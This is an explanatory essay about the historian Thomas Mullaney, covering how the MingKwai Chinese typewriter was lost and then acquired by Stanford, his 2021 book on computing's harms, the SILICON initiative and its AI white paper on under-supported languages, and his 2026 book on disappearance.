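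The account of the refusals comes from Mullaney himself. He does not name the museums that turned him down or say when he asked them. He says the art museums sent him to science museums, but he mentions no reply from a Chinese museum. Lu's museum in Shanghai had been open since 2010, but it had only three Chinese typewriters among more than 500 machines and was hardly the public research archive Mullaney wanted. Dated letters from the museums, or their records of declined offers, would show whether and when they refused him. Mullaney's working papers from these years are also at Stanford, but the Online Archive of California lists them as closed until 2060, pending further review.

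### How the MingKwai was lost

The machine Mullaney most wanted, Lin Yutang's MingKwai, was missing from the collection. The Carl E. Krum Company had built the prototype, which cost Lin more than $120,000. It stalled when he and his daughter showed it to executives of the typewriter maker Remington.

Lin then turned to Mergenthaler Linotype, a Brooklyn maker of typesetting machines. Stanford Report's *MingKwai prototype, the 'origin of Chinese computing,' finds a home at Stanford* says that he sold it the prototype and the commercial rights in 1948. In Made in China Journal's *Lost and Found*, Yangyang Cheng writes that the company took the prototype that year to find out whether it could be mass-produced, paid Lin $5,000 every six months, and bought the patents only in 1951, for $25,000. By then the Communists had won the civil war, and the company's executives doubted that the new government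 would respect foreign patents. Mao had also called for writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, which would have made the machine pointless.

Greenwood dates the disappearance to an office move in the 1950s, but a story told by Lin's daughter, Lin Tai-yi, suggests that it happened later. On a business trip in the 1960s, she telephoned Mergenthaler and, after many calls, reached an engineer who had worked on the machine. He told her that three months earlier the company had moved from Brooklyn to Long Island and thrown out a great deal, including the MingKwai, which had sat in his office for more than ten years. The 1960s seem more likely, because her account is more detailed and she made the call herself. She offered to put a notice in the company's bulletin in case somebody had taken the machine home, but the engineer thought it wouldn't help.

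In 2017 Mullaney wrote in *The Chinese Typewriter* that the prototype had most likely ended up on a scrapheap. He later said on the Made in China Journal podcast that he had had "complete empirical assurance that it was gone". He was too certain, because a machine can survive after a company throws it out. Douglas Arthur Jung, a toolmaker at Mergenthaler, had probably taken it home during the move. He kept it in a wooden crate, and his son later took it with him to Arizona.

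### How Stanford got it

Stanford Magazine's *The Mystery of the MingKwai* (2026) gives the fullest account of the recovery. After Jung's son died, his daughter Jennifer Felix had his belongings trucked to Long Island without looking through them. On 23 January 2025 her husband, Nelson, emptied the storage unit and brought the crate home. He posted photographs on the Facebook page "What's My Typewriter Worth?" and asked whether the machine was worth anything. His post said it came from her grandfather's basement, which is why many reports, including Stanford's first announcement, mention a basement in New York.

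Hundreds of people replied, and many of them tagged Mullaney, who was in Chicago to give a talk. He recognised the machine at once and was afraid the couple would sell it before he could reach them. He posted a plea asking them not to sell, and searched for Nelson Felix in online directories until the couple answered a few hours later. When they spoke the next day, he told them the decision was theirs but he hoped the machine would go to a museum. He feared that if it were auctioned, it might disappear into a rich person's holiday home.

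The Felixes sold it to Stanford Libraries in April 2025 for an undisclosed sum. The Bin Lin and Daisy Liu Family Foundation paid for the machine and set up a fund for its care. *MingKwai*, the Wende Museum's announcement of a talk Mullaney gave in September 2026, credits him with negotiating the purchase. He was therefore advising the sellers while working for the university that bought the machine. Jennifer Felix has said she is glad it went to Stanford, where people would appreciate it.

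Mullaney's defence of his own collection does not apply to the MingKwai, because other institutions wanted it. Cheng reports that someone from a Lin Yutang museum in mainland China asked for it as a donation. Another commenter offered to buy it for the Computer Museum of the Chinese Computer Federation, then under construction in eastern China and much like the kind of place Mullaney had failed to find a few years earlier. Others proposed the Lin Yutang House in Taipei, Lin's last home and now a museum of his life. Many Taiwanese commenters were upset that the machine might go to the mainland, since Lin had been a fierce critic of Mao.

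Cheng thinks it would be a mistake to insist that the typewriter belongs on Chinese soil, because Lin designed it in New York and American engineers built it there. But she regrets that most Chinese speakers will not be able to see it, and that Lin never got to take it to China as he had hoped. The case for Stanford is mainly practical. The owners were free to choose, and the library had a donor, a related collection and a specialist who had studied the machine for years.

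### What people can see and study now

Stanford has since received other material. In June 2025 it announced the gift of the archive of H. C. Tien (1929–2015), a Beijing-born psychiatrist in Michigan. In *The H.C. Tien Collection on Chinese Computing*, Jordan (2025) describes Tien's medical office, which also housed a Double Pigeon typewriter and an IBM computer the size of a refrigerator. Tien invented Pinxxiee, a way of entering Chinese in Latin letters, and founded a company in the early 1980s to sell it, but the company made little money. Mullaney had written about Tien in 2018, and he helped Tien's son, Aled, preserve the papers.

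In the summer of 2025, a typewriter exhibition at a library in Maine included a large metal disc covered in Chinese characters. David Adams had bought it from a truckload of old typewriters in the early 1980s for $17, all the cash he had on him. Mullaney identified it as the main part of Devello Sheffield's 1897 typewriter, which he had listed as "gone" in his 2021 essay. In November 2025, the Adams family agreed to give the disc to Stanford.

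The collection is not easy to see. In 2021 Mullaney wrote that it would be open to anyone, whatever their affiliation, but Stanford Libraries describes it as still being processed. The library says grants are available to scholars who want to work with it, and on a page updated in March 2026, it asks outside visitors to contact the staff before making plans. Mullaney's books cite items he collected himself, so other historians need to see those items to check his reading.

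The MingKwai has mostly appeared at special events. In July 2025 Feng reported that it would soon go on public display. Stanford held a symposium on it that December, and in May 2026 Mullaney showed it to a small group of typographers at a conference. ATypI's notice for that tour, *MingKwai revealed*, still described it as "soon accessible" to scholars and the public. The library hopes to create an East Asia Media Lab where it can display the MingKwai and Sheffield's disc together.

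Mullaney also wants to build a working replica, since nobody dares to operate the original. He will not let anyone remove more than its detachable cover, because nobody would know how to put the rest back together. In October 2025 his team, which includes engineers and medical researchers, scanned the machine in a hospital CT scanner to see the parts inside. They were also taking casts and measurements, but had not built the replica when Stanford Magazine described the project in early 2026.

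Others, including the Chinese design studio HTX Studio, had already tried to rebuild the machine from Lin's patents, with limited success. Language Log's *The (ir)reality of the MingKwai typewriter, part 2* (2026), which considers the MingKwai a fiasco, cites the studio's money troubles as a sign of how expensive such a machine is to make. The researchers who reconstructed Lin's typing system worked without the prototype. According to Sixth Tone, they used a document at the Lin Yutang House containing 36 tables of characters, one for each type-bearing bar in the machine.

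Historians therefore already know a good deal about which keys produced which characters. A replica would be more useful for testing how well the mechanism worked. The prototype failed in front of Remington's executives, and a copy that people could type on for weeks might show whether that was bad luck or a weakness in the design.

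## What does he say about computing and AI, and what does he do now?

In 2021, the year he gave his collection to Stanford, Mullaney also published a book about present-day technology, *Your Computer Is on Fire* (MIT Press). He and his co-editors, Benjamin Peters, Mar Hicks and Kavita Philip, set out to convince engineers, and students about to become engineers, that the harm computing does is not a series of accidents. The book has sixteen chapters by sixteen scholars, and Mullaney wrote the opening introduction and the last chapter.

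### The argument of 2021

Mullaney's introduction begins with excuses he often heard from the industry. If a webcam cannot detect a Black user's face, the maker blames bad training data. If a company employs few women, it blames a "pipeline problem". If Google's software labels photographs of Black people as gorillas, the answer is that engineers will fix it in the next release. Some of these explanations may be true, but Mullaney objects that they all leave the same people in charge, because if every failure is a technical fault, the people who built the system are the obvious ones to repair it and nobody else gets a say.

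He also argues that prejudice is harder to fight once it is part of a program. An applicant can argue with a biased loan officer, but may never learn that a scoring program has the same bias. He reminds readers that computing is physical. He cites an estimate that data centres alone used more than 2% of the world's energy, and he lists the miners, cable layers and content moderators whose work users seldom see.

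Mullaney addresses part of the introduction to his own colleagues. He thought humanities scholars had weakened good research with phrases such as "can be thought of as", so the editors made most of the chapter titles flat assertions. This makes the book lively, but some titles claim more than the chapters do. "Your AI Is a Human", by Sarah T. Roberts, is mainly about content moderation. Harrison, reviewing the book for a University of Texas journal, quotes Roberts as saying that this work had fallen largely to people, often contractors, though the public thought it was automated. That was a fair point about social media in 2021, but the title was too broad as a general statement about AI then, and it describes the systems of 2026 poorly.

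Mullaney's own chapter, "Typing Is Dead", extends the argument of his typewriter books to other scripts. Lo summarises it in *Autocomplete*, a column for the *South China Morning Post*. When engineers adapted the Remington typewriter and its QWERTY keyboard to languages it did not suit, they usually changed the writing rather than the machine. Early Thai typewriters left out letters that did not fit. Korean designers tried moving the bottom half of each syllable block to its right-hand side, and reformers proposed printing Arabic letters separately, although people had always joined them. Mullaney calls this "invasive surgery" and notes that educated local reformers were often its keenest supporters.

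Chinese could not be cut down in this way, so its engineers turned to retrieval. The chapter adds that Samuel Caldwell, the MIT engineer behind the Sinotype, analysed 2,121 common characters with the Harvard linguist Yang Lien-sheng. They found that the first five or six strokes were typically enough to tell one character from the rest, so an operator could stop before completing it. Lo takes this as an early form of autocomplete and as one of the inspirations for the version now on phones. The claim that it inspired the modern version is harder to accept, for the reasons Unger gave.

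Reviewers mostly liked *Your Computer Is on Fire*, but several wanted to know how to fix the problems it describes. strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2021* (2021) chose it as the best technology book of the year but noted that it lacks concrete recommendations for company policy and an outline of wider policy changes. The Wikipedia article *Your Computer Is on Fire* quotes The Register's reviewer, who complained that the book "lacks specifics" on regulating AI, privacy, monopolies and tax.

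The book does contain some answers. Loeb's admiring review, *Burn It All*, quotes Hicks's introduction, which asks readers to support workers, vote for regulation and join or back protests. Kneese (2021), in *Chasing White Supremacy into Tech's Lairs*, thinks it is a mistake to expect any technical fix and puts more faith in employees who organise. Mullaney himself hoped that students would read the book, take jobs in science and engineering, and agitate from the inside. These answers rebut the charge that the authors only complain, but they would not help a legislator much, since "vote for regulation" does not specify which regulation.

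Mullaney's discussion of AI in that introduction is also dated. His examples of faulty cameras and image labels come from 2009 to 2016, and his example of advanced AI is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a Go champion in 2016. His list of things that needed questioning has lasted better. It included algorithmic policing, weapons that choose their own targets, and the privileged place of English and the Latin alphabet in computing. He has since tried to do something practical about the last of these.

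### What a language needs on a phone

Mullaney directs SILICON, a Stanford initiative that exists because most languages work badly or not at all on digital devices. *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*, a white paper by Pava, Mullaney and colleagues, describes what is missing. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published it in February 2026.

The first requirement is encoding. A phone stores and sends each character as a number rather than a shape, and an international standard called Unicode determines which number belongs to which character. A script that is not in Unicode has no standard numbers to send. The receiving phone also needs a font to turn the numbers back into legible shapes, and the sender needs a keyboard layout or an input method to type the characters.

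The phone's software also needs data on a language's conventions, such as its date formats and plural rules. Unicode collects this data in a shared database, the Common Locale Data Repository, and developers cannot properly translate menus without it. Communities that have recently invented a script need all of this too, but they must first get the script into the Unicode standard.

With these basics, a person can write a message. Tools such as spell-checkers, screen readers for blind users, and filters for spam and abuse come later. Pava and colleagues point out that people who can get online in their own language but lack these filters are more exposed to fraud and harassment than English speakers.

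They estimate that over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages are digitally disadvantaged, meaning they lack some part of this support. These languages are in very different situations. In the white paper's table, 3,996 languages show no sign of digital support, and another 3,304 have only some digital content or encoding tools. Only 33, including Latin, have everything up to virtual assistants. Mongolian counts as disadvantaged because the encoding of its script is still incomplete or inconsistent, even though researchers have plenty of Mongolian text. Māori has much less text but good tools.

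Money and organisation explain much of the gap. Volunteers, linguists and small charities do most of the work, often without knowing of each other, and companies hesitate to release a poor tool for fear of embarrassment. Some communities do not want outsiders' help because governments have suppressed their language and, more recently, technology companies have mistreated them. People who cannot type their language also produce little of the digital text that developers need to build better tools.

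Pava and colleagues go further and describe digital exclusion and language death as closely linked, each making the other worse. This is plausible for a small language whose young speakers text in a bigger one. But their own examples show that the two don't always occur together. Irish is endangered despite good state-funded digital support, while Taiwanese Hokkien has tens of millions of speakers and very little support. Digital tools may help a community that wants to keep its language, but they can't ensure that parents speak it to their children.

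According to Stanford University's *Stanford initiative seeks to bring more languages online*, from April 2025, SILICON supports researchers, designers and programmers through a "practitioners program" and trains students, many of whom have a family connection to an under-supported language. Two of the first interns it placed with Unicode, Helena Aytenfisu and Emiyare Cyril Ikwut-Ukwa, improved the tool contributors use to enter data in the locale repository. In January 2025, SILICON held a conference on type design and a "datathon", where groups worked on encoding particular languages.

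Mullaney thinks many of the remaining obstacles are small. For example, somebody has to confirm how a language abbreviates the days of the week, or a scholar needs a plane ticket to see an old manuscript. He compared the work to "being a wedding planner" rather than to cracking nuclear fusion. The comparison fits SILICON's part, which is to introduce people and pay for things, but it makes the whole job sound easier than it is, because he also needs help from large companies that have little reason to give it.

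### What AI can speed up

The white paper goes through the stages of bringing a language online and looks for places where AI could save time. Transcription is the clearest case. A person may need up to an hour to transcribe one minute of recorded speech, and speech recognition can produce a first draft, sometimes for languages missing from its training data. Software that reads scanned pages has cut manual transcription time by at least half.

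AI can also help earlier, when a community is settling its spelling. A model that links letters to sounds can detect contradictions in the proposed rules. Image generators can draft the rest of a font from a few sample characters. This would save a great deal of drawing for the Naxi Dongba script of southwestern China, which has more than 1,000 characters. Later, language models can help build collections of text. Researchers at Dartmouth used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, with human experts to expand a corpus of Nüshu, a rare script that Yao women in China used in the nineteenth century.

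These results come from separate projects. Pava and colleagues admit there is little agreement on how widely people in the field have adopted such tools or which help most. Nobody has yet shown how much sooner a whole language gets online with AI.

Urdu shows why the saving might be modest. Its readers prefer a style called *nastaʿlīq*, which is hard to turn into a font because the words slope downwards and letters change shape according to their neighbours. The first Urdu keyboard for the iPhone's operating system appeared only in the early 2010s. Apple still displayed Urdu in *naskh*, the simpler style usual for Arabic, until an open letter went viral in 2014 and helped persuade it to adopt a *nastaʿlīq* font. Calligraphers meanwhile spent ten years drawing the first locally developed digital font by hand. Researchers then built an open Urdu dataset, which made autocorrect and predictive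 text possible. Some programs still display the script badly.

An image model might have saved the calligraphers years of work, but it could not have made Apple install the result. Pava and colleagues similarly conclude that success often depends less on a technical breakthrough than on getting companies to adopt what already exists. AI also cannot decide for a community whether it wants a written language or which of several spellings is correct, and an encoding proposal has to wait until the writing system is stable.

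Their first recommendation is therefore that speakers make the decisions from the start, including whether to digitise the language at all, and control what happens to their recordings and texts. They want a single, regularly updated index of which languages have which tools, because the existing lists conflict. They also suggest doing more of the work in parallel. For instance, type designers can begin before Unicode has finished encoding a script, and volunteers can record speech while others still work on the spelling.

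The authors give less advice about companies. They ask researchers to work with industry and policymakers to find out what discourages adoption, and then to create "policies or partnership models" that encourage it. They do not say who should pay, or what should happen if a company refuses. The Urdu case suggests that public embarrassment works, at least for a language with enough speakers to make an open letter go viral.

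### His views on AI

Mullaney's remarks on AI are mostly about who gets left out. In the 2025 Stanford article, he compared the present to a flood in which an ark is being built, and said that languages not on the ark "are not going to make it into the next age". Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford computer scientist, gave some support for this in the same article. He said that Meta's latest models had trained on roughly 30 trillion words, and that the disadvantage of a language with little text gets worse at that scale.

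The white paper gives reasons to doubt that small languages are about to be shut out of AI for good. Some systems can now learn to speak a language from five minutes of recordings, and others from text alone. Te Hiku Media, a Māori non-profit, built a strong speech recogniser after persuading thousands of people to record themselves, and kept control of the data. So a small language can still catch up in particular tasks, even if it falls further behind English in the largest general models.

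Language models also cost more to use in some languages than in others. Companies that sell access to them charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and their software splits some languages into many more tokens than English. Speakers of Bengali, Amharic or Santali pay at least six times as much for the same task, according to Pava and colleagues, who blame the design of the software, not the languages. They want speakers involved in everything from splitting words to setting prices. Mullaney does not discuss, in the white paper or his 2021 introduction, whether advanced AI could escape human control.

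In April 2025 he was running SILICON jointly with Elaine Treharne, a Stanford English professor, but since then the white paper and ATypI have both called him its director. ATypI also lists him in 2026 as UNESCO Chair in Digital Futures at Stanford, where he also heads the Science, Technology and Society Program. The white paper's note on him does not mention the chair, so he may have taken it up after February.

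### *How We Disappear*

Mullaney's newest book, published by W. W. Norton in June 2026, returns to the question behind Project Absentia, the lecture series on disappearance that led him to typewriters, but this time he starts with his parents. *Things Fall Apart*, a review by the literary scholar Steven Kellman in The American Scholar, recounts how Mullaney went home to Maryland to look after them both and, when his father died suddenly, had to deal with the boxes of papers, clothes and objects left behind. He treated them like an archive, deciding what to keep and in what order. After his mother died, he learned that she had hidden that she was Jewish, which meant he was Jewish too and the family history he knew was wrong.

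Mullaney then turns to information in general, complaining in an extract in *Popular Science* that people imagine it as a sort of fluid that a hard drive can hold more or less of (Mullaney, 2026). He instead defines information as whatever someone has put "in formation", and says that everything in formation eventually falls back into disorder (Stanford History Department, *How We Disappear*, 2026).

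This is also true of new media. Photographs fade, and floppy disks last longer than the machines that can read them. Nobody can now read Linear A, the script of Minoan Crete. Mullaney adds that a record is incomplete from the start, because "every act of recording is also an act of not recording everything else". His mother's secret is a good example of how a family can keep every document it has and still lose the most important fact.

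Kellman liked the book and found Mullaney calmer than most people about all this loss. Mullaney suggests we study decay patiently, as a researcher would, instead of lamenting it. The other early responses were also favorable, though they came from people with reason to praise the book. Zakarin, in *Thomas S. Mullaney, "How We Disappear"*, introduced his third podcast interview with Mullaney by calling the book a perfect bridge to the wider reading public. Chloe, in *How We Disappear by Thomas S. Mullaney*, a bookseller's notice from North Carolina, said the book made her think about whether our attempts to preserve ourselves work.

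None of them raises what seems the main difficulty, which is that "entropy" can become a soothing word that hides who is responsible. Kellman reports that Mullaney's examples of decay include the cells that die so that a foetus can have separate fingers, and also the phones and game consoles that manufacturers design to go out of date. Cell death is a biological process, but the manufacturers could have decided otherwise. So could the governments that spent generations suppressing many of the languages now dying. Mullaney himself warned in 2021 against soothing words that hide who is responsible for what computers do.

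His calm about disappearance also seems at odds with his work raising money and making phone calls to stop languages from disappearing. He partly answered this in 2025 when speaking about SILICON. He said preservation could mean scanning things and putting them "behind glass" or giving a language what it needs to be "as kinetic and alive as possible", and he plainly preferred the second. A language that people use every day will keep changing and losing words, and he can accept that kind of loss while still wanting its speakers to have a keyboard for it.
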